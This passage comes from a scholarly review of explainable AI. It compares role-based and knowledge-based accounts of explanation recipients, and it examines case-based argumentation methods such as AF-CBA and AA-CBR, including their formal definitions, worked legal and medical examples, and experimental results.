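Role lists are more flexible than the criticism implies. Tomsett and colleagues let roles overlap and change. For example, a defendant's lawyers become examiners when there is an appeal. Langer and colleagues also let their classes overlap, and they suggest sub-classes because novice and expert developers may want different things.

Suresh et al. acknowledge that roles can overlap, but overlap does not address their point that a person's needs change within a single role. Tomsett et al.'s six roles do not distinguish a doctor in her first week with a system from the same doctor in her third year. Sub-classes could, but dividing every class into novices and experts adds knowledge as a second dimension, which is most of what Suresh et al. want. The remaining disagreement is about how finely to divide knowledge.

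The auditor example is only a partial objection to Tomsett et al.'s model, which already assigns examiners the same needs as creators without requiring examiners to be experts. The model lacks guidance on presenting a system's internals to an auditor who can't read code. A bank could therefore use the role to decide what the auditor may see, and a knowledge profile to decide how to present it.

### Rights and duties

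Some people are owed an explanation because of their position, regardless of what they know. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose sister has the same education and background. The sisters have the same knowledge and both may want to contest the refusal, but only the applicant has a claim on the bank. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) examines a definition that captures this difference: someone is a legitimate stakeholder only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. Suresh and colleagues point out that lawyers and activists may also want to contest decisions. This helps a designer anticipate who might use an explanation, but it does not tell the bank whose requests it has to answer.

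Standards and guidance therefore tend to rely on roles. IEEE P7001, a standard on transparency, has a separate scale for each of five groups, including safety certifiers and accident investigators. The EU's AI Act, as Hummel and colleagues describe it, calls for information that enables deployers to interpret a system's output. Accountability also requires naming the people who hold particular roles, which a list of what the bank's staff know would not do. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations, includes a "responsibility explanation", in which the organisation tells people who is accountable at each stage and whom to contact for a human review.

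Suresh et al. show their concern about power when they discuss a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood who wants to contest a refusal. They argue that telling him he would have got the loan with $3,000 more income puts the burden on him and helps to preserve the existing hierarchy. They would rather alert him to possible discrimination by the algorithm. He might want both, since the income figure could help him get a loan next year. But their nine kinds of knowledge leave out the main source of his weak position, which is that he is an applicant and the bank can refuse him.

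## Prakken and Ratsma's arguments from earlier cases

Suresh and colleagues, like most of the researchers before them, described the people who need explanations and left the content of those explanations to existing methods. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, focus on what an explanation should contain. They treat a model's training data as precedents, meaning earlier cases with known outcomes. To defend an output, their software cites the most similar earlier case with the same outcome, raises the objections an opposing lawyer could raise, and answers them.

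The method is local, post-hoc and model-agnostic. It needs the training data with their outcomes and a way to observe the model's outputs. Someone must also know which outcome each feature favours, and the method handles only two possible outcomes. Later papers call it AF-CBA.

Prakken and Ratsma's method comes from research on AI and law. In the 1980s, Rissland and Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets by citing precedents, pointing out how they differed from the current case, and citing counterexamples. Aleven's later system, CATO, added ways of playing down such differences. Confalonieri (2025) reports that Atkinson and colleagues argued in a 2020 study that this tradition best captures how legal decisions depend on values and remain open to dispute. The older programs generated arguments about cases whose outcome was still open, whereas Prakken and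 Ratsma's method generates arguments for an outcome the model has already produced. They think the method could also suit commercial decisions, such as hiring and lending.

### When a precedent forces a decision

In the running example, a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing a trade secret. Each case consists of factors, which are yes-or-no features that favour one side. The example has two precedents, c1 and c2, and a new case that a model has classified as misuse, so the plaintiff should win.

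| Factor | Favours | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information was obtainable elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
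| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To find out whether the precedents settle the new case, Prakken and Ratsma use a rule by the philosopher John Horty. A precedent forces a decision if the new case is at least as strong for the precedent's outcome as the precedent was. For an outcome s, let X⁺ be the factors in a set X that favour s, and X⁻ those that favour the other outcome. Then:

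X ≤ₛ Y if and only if X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

X ≤ₛ Y means that Y has every factor favouring outcome s that X has, and no factor against s that X lacks. When this holds, a precedent with facts X and outcome s forces the same outcome in a new case with facts Y. For example, if one plaintiff won, a plaintiff with a stronger case must also win.

So c1 forces a win for any plaintiff who took security measures and whom the defendant deceived, unless the product could be reverse-engineered. c2 forces a win for the defendant if the information was obtainable elsewhere, the plaintiff had disclosed it, and no factor favours the plaintiff except perhaps a bribe. Neither precedent covers the new case, so the court can decide it either way. Horty (2025) discusses this freedom at book length in *The logic of precedent*, since earlier decisions in common law are supposed to constrain later courts without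 deciding everything for them.

Even when a precedent forces nothing, one can list what stands in the way. A relevant difference is anything that makes the new case f weaker than the precedent c for the precedent's own outcome. Prakken and Ratsma define it in two clauses, one for precedents with the same outcome as the new case and one for precedents with the opposite outcome, but both amount to this:

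D(c, f) = (c⁺ \ f⁺) ∪ (f⁻ \ c⁻)

Here "\" means "without", and the plus and minus signs refer to the outcome of c. The first part contains favourable factors that the new case lacks, and the second contains unfavourable factors that are new. In the example:

- D(c1, f) = {deceived, reverse-engineerable}
- D(c2, f) = {obtainable elsewhere, security measures}

A precedent forces its outcome exactly when this set is empty. Neither of the two sets above contains the other, and Prakken and Ratsma prove that this always holds for two precedents with opposite outcomes that both differ from the new case. Comparing the sets can therefore never show that one such precedent is more similar to the new case than the other, so someone has to argue about whether the differences matter.

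### The argument game

For the argument itself, Prakken and Ratsma use a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's argumentation frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, and leave out the arguments' content.

The *grounded extension* of a framework is the most cautious set of arguments to accept. One first accepts every argument that has no attacker and rejects whatever those arguments attack. One then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. If A attacks B and B attacks C, the grounded extension contains A and C. If A and B only attack each other, it contains neither.

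Whether a single argument belongs to the grounded extension can also be tested with a game. A proponent puts the argument forward, an opponent attacks it, and each player must then attack the other's last move. Unlike the opponent, the proponent can only reply with an argument that the opponent's last argument does not attack back. A player who cannot move loses. The original argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to answer everything the opponent might try. Prakken and Ratsma define an explanation as such a strategy, which forms a tree with a branch for each possible attack. One program works out both players' moves.

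### The trade-secrets dialogue

The proponent must open with a precedent that has the same outcome as the new case and shares at least one factor favouring that outcome. It must also be a "best" precedent, meaning that no other precedent with that outcome has only some of its relevant differences from the new case. In the example, c1 is the only candidate, and the shared factor is the security measures.

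The opponent can attack c1 by pointing out favourable factors that the new case lacks (*MissingPro*), pointing out new unfavourable ones (*NewCon*), or citing a precedent with the opposite outcome as a counterexample.

| Opponent's attack on c1 | Possible replies | What the reply claims |
|---|---|---|
| MissingPro: there was no deception | pSubstitutes: bribery for deception | Both are questionable ways to get a secret |
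| | cCancels: no longer obtainable elsewhere | The defendant has lost a point too, which makes up for the missing deception |
| NewCon: the product could be reverse-engineered | cSubstitutes: reverse engineering for availability elsewhere | In both cases, others could get the information |
| | pCancels: bribery | The bribe outweighs the new point for the defendant |
| Counterexample: the defendant won in c2 | Transformed | After the other replies, c1 fits the new case completely |

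The letters p and c stand for factors pro and con the outcome. If an objection concerns several factors, the proponent can use substitution for some of them and cancellation for the rest.

Each reply to MissingPro or NewCon also changes the precedent. Suppose the proponent chooses the two substitutions. The original c1 contains deception, security measures, availability elsewhere and disclosure. Putting bribery in place of deception gives:

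c1″ (plaintiff won): bribed, security measures, obtainable elsewhere, disclosed

Putting reverse engineering in place of availability elsewhere then gives:

c1′ (plaintiff won): bribed, security measures, reverse-engineerable, disclosed

The transformed precedent c1′ has no relevant differences from the new case, so it would force a win for the plaintiff. The proponent also uses the Transformed move to attack c2. Citing c1 again would not work, because c1 and c2 attack each other and the proponent needs a one-way attack. Nothing in the framework attacks the Transformed move, so its attack on c2 is one-way and the opponent has no moves left.

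The transformed precedent is identical to the new case, with the plaintiff's win attached, so simply assuming it would be circular. The dialogue improves on this by breaking the assumption into claims that people can dispute, such as whether bribing an employee is as bad as deceiving the owner. A defendant who wants to contest the output gets a list of points to attack. The method is well suited to contesting decisions, a purpose that Arrieta et al. and Langer et al. both left out of their lists.

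The definitions don't prevent the proponent from using the bribe twice, once as a substitute for the deception and once to outweigh the reverse engineering. This is too permissive, because it counts a single point in the plaintiff's favour as two.

### Dimensions

Many features have more than two values. A dimension is a feature whose values can be ordered by how strongly they favour an outcome. In the second version of the example, security measures start at minimal and increase to controlled access to the premises, then restricted entry for visitors, then restrictions on employees. Disclosure becomes the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and a higher number favours the defendant.

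Horty's rule applies here with little change. A precedent forces its outcome if the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension. The next table compares the new case with c1.

| Dimension | c1 (plaintiff won) | New case | New case is better or worse for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes | No | Worse |
| Bribery | No | Yes | Better |
| Security measures | Restricted entry for visitors | Controlled access to premises | Worse |
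| Obtainable elsewhere | Yes | No | Better |
| Reverse-engineerable | No | Yes | Worse |
| Outsiders told | 20 | 10 | Better |

Again, c1 does not force a win for the plaintiff. Case c2 does not force a win for the defendant either, because the plaintiff in that case had taken only minimal measures and the information could be obtained elsewhere.

The dialogue is simpler than before. The opponent can still cite counterexamples, but a single *Worse* move replaces MissingPro and NewCon and lists all three dimensions on which the new case is worse. The proponent answers with *Compensates*, claiming that some or all of the dimensions on which the new case is better make up for the worse ones. (The paper's worked example lists only bribery and disclosure as better dimensions, but availability elsewhere also fits the paper's definition.) The simpler moves omit reasons, so *Compensates* does not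 show whether the bribe resembles the deception or outweighs the reverse engineering, although Prakken and Ratsma note that one could add such reasons at a lower level.

They also treat a factor as a dimension with two values. Prakken (2020), in an earlier paper also called *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, had kept factors and dimensions separate, because the absence of a bribe may be neutral rather than favour the defendant. With this change, a factor can make up for a worse value on a dimension, as the bribe does here for the weaker security.

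Compensates also transforms the precedent, giving it the new case's values on the dimensions where the new case is worse. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is crude. The problem is clearest in the restatement in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022), which changes only the worse values. The altered c1 would then be a case in which a plaintiff won without any deception or bribery, although the information was obtainable elsewhere, the product could be reverse-engineered and 20 outsiders knew the secret. This altered precedent forces the right outcome in the new case, but few lawyers would accept it as a precedent. The recipient should therefore look at the list of better and worse dimensions and ignore the altered precedent.

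The method also requires that increasing a dimension's value always supports the same outcome. It can't represent blood pressure, for example, if both high and low values point to a disease and normal values point away from it.

### What a recipient learns

Prakken and Ratsma prove several theorems about what a winning strategy means. For a recipient, everything depends on which outcomes the precedents force.

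| Outcomes forced by precedents | Course of the dialogue | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's output | The proponent cites a precedent with no relevant differences, and the opponent cannot reply | A case that was no stronger had the same outcome |
| Neither | The opponent raises differences and the proponent answers them | Which assumptions would make the precedent decisive |
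| Only the opposite of the output | The proponent can still win if there is a precedent to cite | Accepting the output would make the case base inconsistent |
| Both | Each side can cite a precedent with no relevant differences | The earlier cases already contradict each other |

A case base, the collection of precedents, is inconsistent if one case is at least as strong for an outcome as another case that had that outcome, but was decided the opposite way. In the paper's example, a master's programme admitted an earlier applicant who was no better than the current one in any respect, and rejected another who was at least as good in every respect. The precedents therefore force both admission and rejection. The applicant might well want to know this, because it suggests that the decision could have gone either way.

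When the precedents force neither outcome, the explanation consists of assumptions. Prakken and Ratsma suggest how such an explanation might read in plain language, using a telecom customer who a model predicts will stay with the company. The software compares him with an earlier customer who stayed. He has been a customer for three months less and has paid $21 less in total, and both differences make him less likely to stay. But he pays $7 less per month, pays by automatic bank transfer, shares the subscription with a partner, and is a man, whereas the earlier customer was a woman. The precedent forces the prediction only on the assumption that the last four differences make up for the first two.

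Unlike a feature-relevance score, this explanation gives no weights, but it shows a real earlier case and the comparisons the prediction would have to withstand. It also shows that the method counts being male as a point in favour of staying, which someone might question. Prakken and Ratsma claim that such explanations are selective and contrastive in Miller's sense, because they include only relevant differences and address precedents for the other outcome. The claim about contrast seems right for the trade-secrets example, where the dialogue has to include a reply to c2. It is weaker when a single precedent decides the outcome and the opponent has no reply.

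### A proponent who can always win

The set of features in a reply can be empty. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures, but the defendant neither deceived nor bribed anyone. The information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff had told outsiders. If a model classifies this as misuse, the proponent can cite c1. The opponent objects that there was no deception. The new case has no feature that could substitute for deception, so the proponent replies with an empty set, in effect claiming that the deception never mattered. No move attacks such a reply, so the proponent wins.

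Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent has a winning strategy whenever there is a precedent to cite and the permitted replies cover every objection. They concede that an empty reply is a weak justification. A win is therefore not evidence that an output is right, and a company that told people only that its software had "justified" a decision would be misleading them. The useful information is what the proponent had to assume to win.

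Stricter rules about permitted replies would make the game a real test. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that the proponent wins with a given precedent exactly when the precedent forces the outcome or the rules let the better features compensate for the worse ones. They point out that the rules in the 2022 paper's example and experiments allow every compensation. They illustrate a stricter rule with predictions of whether convicts will reoffend. A model rates a 50-year-old with five earlier offences as high-risk, and the precedent is a 45-year-old with four. Greater age counts against a high-risk rating, but the rule could be that four or more earlier offences outweigh any other difference. The proponent would then win this case, but could not use the rule or the same precedent to defend a high-risk rating for a 50-year-old with three offences.

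The same theorem shows that the method does not strictly need a game. One can describe it as a search for a best precedent that forces the outcome, either outright or once permitted compensations are counted. The dialogue may still make the result easier to follow, but Prakken and Ratsma did not test their explanations on people.

They call their model "top-level" because it does not specify why a reply should be acceptable. They suggest two sources of reasons. CATO had a hierarchy that grouped specific factors under more abstract ones, so a program could justify a substitution by finding that bribery and deception are both questionable means. A cancellation can be justified by appealing to values, as when someone who thinks the bribe outweighs the reverse engineering might put honesty above economic competition. An expert could enter such reasons in advance, or users could add their own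 during the dialogue.

Adding reasons would improve the explanations considerably, but whoever writes the rules would decide which outputs the method can defend. If the system's owner writes them, the conflict of interest is the same as in Tomsett et al.'s proposal to let owners decide who sees what. Letting the recipient add reasons would help only if the recipient could also make the proponent lose.

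### Features that depend on each other

The method also takes from research on AI and law the assumption that factors and dimensions are independent, so it can't represent a factor that favours an outcome only when another factor is present. Prakken and Ratsma give the example of a mushroom whose purple colour makes it more likely to be edible, but only if it is large. The method would have to treat purple as a sign of edibility in every mushroom or in none, which could be a dangerous mistake.

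Their telecom example has a similar problem. The total a customer has paid depends on the monthly charge and the length of the subscription, so it is hardly a separate consideration. A lower monthly charge counts in favour of staying, but it also reduces the total, which counts against staying. The recipient sees two differences against the prediction and four in favour, although some of them reflect the same fact.

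Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the assumption may make the method less suitable for non-linear models, in which the effect of one feature can depend on another. This is a serious limitation, because complex models such as neural networks most need explaining and are usually non-linear. A linear scorecard fits the assumption much better, but people can often read it directly.

Access to the data is a practical obstacle. One reason to use a model-agnostic method is that a company may keep its model secret, but such a company may be just as unwilling to share its training data. The precedents may also contain personal details, as in Tomsett et al.'s bail scenario. The owner could run the method itself and remove identifying details, but recipients would then have to trust the owner's choice of precedents.

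### Explanation or justification

Prakken and Ratsma's method shows how a different, more understandable model could justify an output, and they acknowledge that this account "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". For example, if the trade-secrets classifier gave bribery no weight and relied entirely on the security measures, the dialogue could still include an argument for its output that compares the bribe with deception. That would be a possible argument for the decision, but it would not faithfully explain how the classifier reached it.

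Rudin's objections therefore clearly apply to this method. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and that its users have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Prakken and Ratsma find a related worry in her paper, that an explanation system might distract people from correct predictions. On this view, the system is a second classifier that must be worse than the first, since otherwise nobody would need the first. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no predictions of its own. It takes the model's output as given, constructs arguments for it and shows what those arguments assume.

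The reply is only partly convincing. When the precedents force the opposite outcome, the method produces a rival verdict, and Prakken and Ratsma say that a mismatch can be grounds for criticising the model. If the model was right and the precedent was an anomaly, the recipient may be misled in the way they deny. The reply also does not answer Rudin's point about faithfulness. She proposes that we stop using the word "explanations" for accounts that do not follow the model's own reasoning, and "justification under stated assumptions" would be a more accurate name for what this method provides.

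Rudin would rather replace opaque models in high-stakes decisions, and she mentions case-based reasoning as one way to build an understandable model. Some researchers have used case-based argumentation to make predictions directly. Prakken and Ratsma answer that the only way to find out which approach is right is to develop and test each. That is reasonable, but Horty's rule could not simply replace the classifier, because it gives no answer when the precedents force neither outcome and two answers when they force both.

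Another possible defence of the method is that justification matters more than explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease. His motive explains the act but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. They compare assessing an AI decision to hearing an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not normally ask what really moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

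On this view, the lack of faithfulness does not rule out Prakken and Ratsma's method. But Babic and colleagues have a more demanding idea of justification, which requires moral reasoning about who benefits and who is harmed, and they doubt that software should do it. They imagine an algorithm that puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young black patients in good health on a waiting list for organs. If earlier lists followed the same pattern, the precedents could support this order, but that would not make it acceptable. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification may become a rationalisation if it does not reflect the real reasons for a decision. That is only part of the danger, because a justification can reflect those reasons perfectly and still be a bad one.

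The comparison with courts is also weak because many training records are not rulings. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so an earlier ruling is a reason to decide the next case the same way. But nobody ruled that a mushroom should be poisonous, that a customer should cancel a subscription or that a borrower should default. Such records are evidence about what is likely to happen next. One unusual record among thousands is weak evidence, yet under Horty's rule it is enough to force an outcome.

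## Tests and revisions of the case-based model

Prakken and Ratsma tested their method on three public data sets, and the results give some indication of how often unusual records cause problems. Mushroom describes 8,124 hypothetical samples, each edible or poisonous. Churn covers 7,032 customers of a telecom company, 27 per cent of whom cancelled. Admission covers 500 applicants to a master's programme, 7.8 per cent of whom are classed as refused.

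Prakken and Ratsma used correlations in the data to decide which outcome each feature favours. If customers with higher monthly charges cancel more often, for example, a higher charge counts in favour of cancelling. For a feature with several categories, such as a mushroom's smell, they ranked the categories by how strongly each correlated with the outcome.

Each record then served in turn as the focus case, with all the others available as precedents. The software had to defend the recorded outcome, so these results apply to explanations of correct predictions.

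| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Deletions needed to make all cases consistent | 26 | 798 | 16 |
| Cases with a trivial winning strategy | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same average for non-trivial cases only | 9 | 19 | 6 |

A case is consistent if no precedent forces the opposite outcome. More than half of the Churn cases are inconsistent. If the software cites an earlier customer who stayed to explain why a customer will stay, the recipient could often reply with another who looked at least as likely to stay but left. Deleting 11 per cent of the records would remove all these conflicts, so a fairly small number of odd customers cause them. More data makes the problem worse, because every new record can contradict the others. In a random sample of 500 Churn customers,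 84.2 per cent of cases were consistent, compared with fewer than half in the full dataset.

A winning strategy is trivial if the proponent can cite a precedent with no relevant differences from the focus case, so in more than nine cases out of ten the recipient would see none of the arguments about which differences matter. Prakken and Ratsma's sample explanation for a mushroom is a table comparing its 21 features with those of a poisonous one. The two differ in cap shape, cap surface, stalk colour and habitat, and none of these differences makes the new mushroom safer. In their theory no explanation is stronger, but a mushroom picker could not learn from the table whether to worry about the fishy smell or the red cap. Prakken and Ratsma suggest also showing cases with the opposite outcome and how they differ from the focus case, which would at least explain why the mushroom was not classified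 as edible.

The more best precedents a case has, the more arbitrary the choice of which one to cite. An applicant to the master's programme would see one earlier applicant, though the software could have cited about 105 others. This matters less when the strategy is trivial, because every best precedent then forces the same outcome. Non-trivial cases have fewer best precedents, but each may require different assumptions, and a company could cite the one whose assumptions look most reasonable.

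Across three case bases of 500 records each, the proponent could defend all but one focus case without an empty reply (a reply that names no compensating feature). This is weak support for the method. Since the rules allowed every compensation, it shows only that the focus case was nearly always better than some best precedent in at least one respect.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

Prakken and Ratsma tested whether explanations of wrong predictions look different from explanations of right ones, since such a difference would help recipients. They trained six kinds of classifier and explained the predictions of the best one for each data set. They left out the Mushroom data set because several classifiers made no errors on it.

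| Data set | Trivial strategies, correct predictions | Trivial strategies, incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Churn, 500 customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Churn, all 7,032 customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Admission | 95.1% | 68.8% |

On the Admission data, the lack of a forcing precedent is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. If 96 per cent of a model's predictions are right, these rates imply that a prediction is right about 97 per cent of the time when a precedent forces it and about 79 per cent when none does. On the full Churn data, a forcing precedent is almost no help in judging whether a prediction is right. If 80 per cent of all predictions are right, about 81 per cent of those forced by a precedent are. This is because there are so many customers on record that the software can find a precedent for nearly any prediction, right or wrong.

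For Churn, conflict among the precedents is a better sign that a prediction may be wrong. The classifier scored 0.891 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones, where 1 is perfect. A customer service worker who knew that the precedents conflicted would have good reason to rely less on the prediction.

These tests provide little evidence about the opaque models the method is meant for. The best classifier for Churn was a logistic regression, which people can read directly. It scored 0.797, against 0.763 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), which supports Rudin's view that an opaque model is often unnecessary. A random forest did best on Admission, but it was so accurate that the figure for incorrect predictions must be based on few cases.

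### AA-CBR, a rival without directions

Prakken and Ratsma's main inspiration was AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning), a model that Čyras, Satoh and Toni introduced in 2016. Its cases have yes-or-no features with no direction. Cases attack each other when one is more specific, meaning it has all the other's features and more.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, illustrate this with a simplified criminal law. The model starts from a default case that has no features and the outcome "not guilty". A past case with the feature "homicide" and the outcome "guilty" attacks the default, because it is more specific and has the opposite outcome. The model would then predict "guilty" for someone who killed in self-defence. If a court acquits that person, a case with the features "homicide" and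 "self-defence" joins the case base and attacks the plain homicide case. This protects the default, so the model would predict "not guilty" for the next such defendant.

If several cases with the same outcome could attack a target, only the least specific ones do, so a case with unnecessary features does not attack when a simpler one can. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes those past cases as irrelevant. The model predicts the default outcome if the default case belongs to the grounded extension, and the other outcome if it does not.

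Prakken and Ratsma applied this approach to their trade-secrets example, in which a model decides for the plaintiff. The plaintiff won precedent c1 and the defendant won precedent c2.

| Method | Use of c1 | Use of c2 | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF-CBA | Cited for the plaintiff | Cited as a counterexample | c1 supports the plaintiff if certain differences make up for others |
| AA-CBR, plaintiff wins by default | None | Attacks the default | c2 is irrelevant because its information was obtainable elsewhere |
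| AA-CBR, defendant wins by default | None | None | The new case is itself an exception to the default |

Prakken and Ratsma write that c2 is missing from the AA-CBR explanation, but their reconstruction includes it when the plaintiff wins by default. Both versions omit c1, so the plaintiff's best precedent plays no part. If AA-CBR were used to predict the outcome from these two precedents, it would return the default, because each precedent has a feature the new case lacks.

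Ignoring direction can discard the most useful precedent. Suppose a bank lends to an applicant with a steady job and one missed payment, and it once lent to someone with the same two features and a bankruptcy. AF-CBA would cite the earlier borrower as a weaker applicant who still got the loan. AA-CBR would drop that case as irrelevant because the new applicant has never been bankrupt. AA-CBR also treats two cases as contradictory only when they have identical features and opposite outcomes, so it would miss most of the conflicts in the Churn data.

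AA-CBR has two advantages over AF-CBA. First, it can represent features that depend on each other. For example, with "poisonous" as the default and one past case of a large purple mushroom that was edible, it would classify another large purple mushroom as edible but a small purple one as poisonous. Second, it can make the prediction itself, so that the debate between cases is how the system reached its output. *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of argumentation-based explanations by Čyras, Rago and colleagues, calls such explanations intrinsic. If AA-CBR is accurate enough to replace the opaque model, they avoid the faithfulness problem that AF-CBA has as a post-hoc method. Prakken and Ratsma mention a study in which AA-CBR beat a neural network and a decision tree on the Mushroom data, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, since several ordinary classifiers made no errors on those data.

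### Contradictory precedents in AF-CBA

Later work on AF-CBA addresses several of the weaknesses the experiments exposed. Van Woerkom and colleagues introduced stricter rules to address the problem that the proponent can always win. To handle contradictory data without deleting records, Peters, Bex and Prakken proposed in *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness* (2022) taking into account how well the rest of the case base supports each precedent.

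Their measure of a precedent's authority uses two counts. The agreement nₐ is the number of cases that are at least as strong for the precedent's outcome and had that outcome, including the precedent itself. The disagreement n_d is the number that are at least as strong for it but had the opposite outcome. These give two scores:

- relative authority = nₐ / (nₐ + n_d)
- absolute authority = nₐ / (number of cases in the case base)

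If three cases agree with a precedent and one disagrees, its relative authority is 0.75. In a case base of 100 cases, its absolute authority is only 0.03, because few cases resemble it. Peters and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the scores, and came to prefer the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. In this example, the harmonic mean would be about 0.06.

Peters, Bex and Prakken later tested the measure on more data in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (2023). The next table compares the original method with the version that uses the harmonic mean. A contradictory forcing is a best precedent that forces the opposite of a case's outcome.

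| Data set | Contradictory forcings, original | Contradictory forcings, revised | Best precedents, original | Best precedents, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's admissions | 496 | 0 | 105.7 | 106.0 |
| Telecom customers | 19,484 | 4 | 33.7 | 43.3 |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 62,600 | 16 | 29.0 | 44.2 |
| Missed medical appointments | 333,584 | 0 | 236.0 | 246.6 |
| Reoffending | 492,176 | 0 | 284.4 | 286.8 |
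| Online payment fraud | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 68.0 |

The published definition does not explain the large drop in contradictory forcings. Under that definition, a precedent is excluded only if another with the same outcome has fewer relevant differences and at least as much authority, so a precedent with no relevant differences can never be excluded, however little authority it has. The software presumably applies some further rule, which anyone who wants to use the method would need to know.

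The revision also leaves the choice among precedents as arbitrary as before, or slightly more so. The contradictions remain in the data but no longer appear in the explanation, so an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would lose the evidence that earlier decisions conflict. It might be better to show the measure to the recipient, for example by saying that three of the four comparable applicants were refused. Peters and colleagues describe the underlying idea as replacing "cases like this always receive" an outcome with "usually", which suits records of what customers or borrowers did much better than Horty's strict rule does.

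*An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) instead develops argument-based explanations for a generalised theory of precedent that allows earlier cases to conflict. This seems closer to the position of a court, which cannot ignore a ruling just because few others agree with it.

### Explanations without the training data

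Another obstacle to using AF-CBA was access to the labelled training data. Peters and colleagues had seen privacy concerns in practice keep this data from employees who could still use the classifier trained on it. They therefore build the case base from the classifier's earlier predictions. The classifier makes a prediction for each new case, and the software explains it using the cases already stored. The new case and its prediction are then added to the case base.

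To test this, they split the Churn data in half, trained a classifier on one half and fed it the other half one customer at a time. They repeated this three times. As the case base grew, the number of best precedents and the share of trivial strategies came close to their values under the real labels. The classifier's labels produced fewer contradictions than the real ones, probably because the classifier gave exceptional customers the outcome their features suggested.

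Peters and colleagues consider it an advantage that the explanations now reflect what the classifier has learned, including its mistakes. This does bring the explanations closer to faithfulness, since the precedents show how the model treats similar cases, and an auditor checking the model's consistency would do well with its predictions. But it makes the explanations less useful for contesting a decision. If a lender's model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, it will have refused many of them before, and the software will cite one of those refusals. An applicant who thinks the model is wrong needs the real outcomes, since repayment records might include self-employed borrowers who repaid.

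### Repairs to AA-CBR

AA-CBR also handles contradictory cases poorly. If one person who committed homicide was found guilty and another with the same recorded features was acquitted, the two cases attack each other, and neither belongs to the grounded extension. Nothing in the extension defends the default, so the model outputs a guilty verdict for the next defendant, although it has accepted no argument for guilt. Paulino-Passos and Toni object that the contradiction itself decides the outcome, and they define a variant that avoids this.

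Another weakness is that all features count equally. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a model that classifies patients' health as good or poor, with "poor" as the default. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health, and another had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises and eats well but has an infection. AA-CBR predicts good health, because the healthy patient's case attacks the default and the infected patient's case is not specific enough to attack the healthy patient's case. A doctor would probably want the infection to matter more.

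Gould and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, ranking cases by their important features and using the others only to break ties, can backfire. Suppose good sleep is also an important feature, and a third past patient slept well and was in good health. For a new patient who exercises and sleeps well, the ranking lets the case with exercise and a good diet block the one with good sleep from attacking the default. The model then excludes the blocking case because the new patient does not have a good diet. It predicts poor health, although every past patient who exercised or slept well was healthy.

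Their own model lets users define several ways of comparing cases and rank those comparisons by importance, and they prove that it follows these preferences where possible. On data from a clinical trial of people with brain tumours, it outperformed other interpretable models. It also lets doctors add medical knowledge, which AF-CBA takes in through feature directions and compensation rules.

Some past cases in AA-CBR can never affect a prediction because no chain of attacks connects them to the default. Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025), in *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, connect these cases by letting cases with the same outcome support each other. They prove that every case then has a path to the default, as long as the default is the least specific case.

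In an example from Gould and colleagues, a model classifies diets as healthy or unhealthy, with "unhealthy" as the default. The new patient eats five fruits a day, drinks plenty of water, eats too many calories and often eats fatty food. AA-CBR ignores a past patient with an unhealthy diet who matched the new patient on fruit, calories and fatty food, and it predicts a healthy diet. With support between cases, the model counts that past patient and predicts an unhealthy diet. Gould and colleagues consider this prediction better because more of the evidence favours it. But two of the four past patients had healthy diets and two had unhealthy ones, so the evidence is balanced unless the default counts as a case. Gould and colleagues leave testing the model's accuracy to future work.

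*Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) concerns learning which past cases AA-CBR should treat as relevant to a new one. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines AA-CBR with a neural network component that separates an input into objects, so that the debate can be about those objects.

### The need for tests with people

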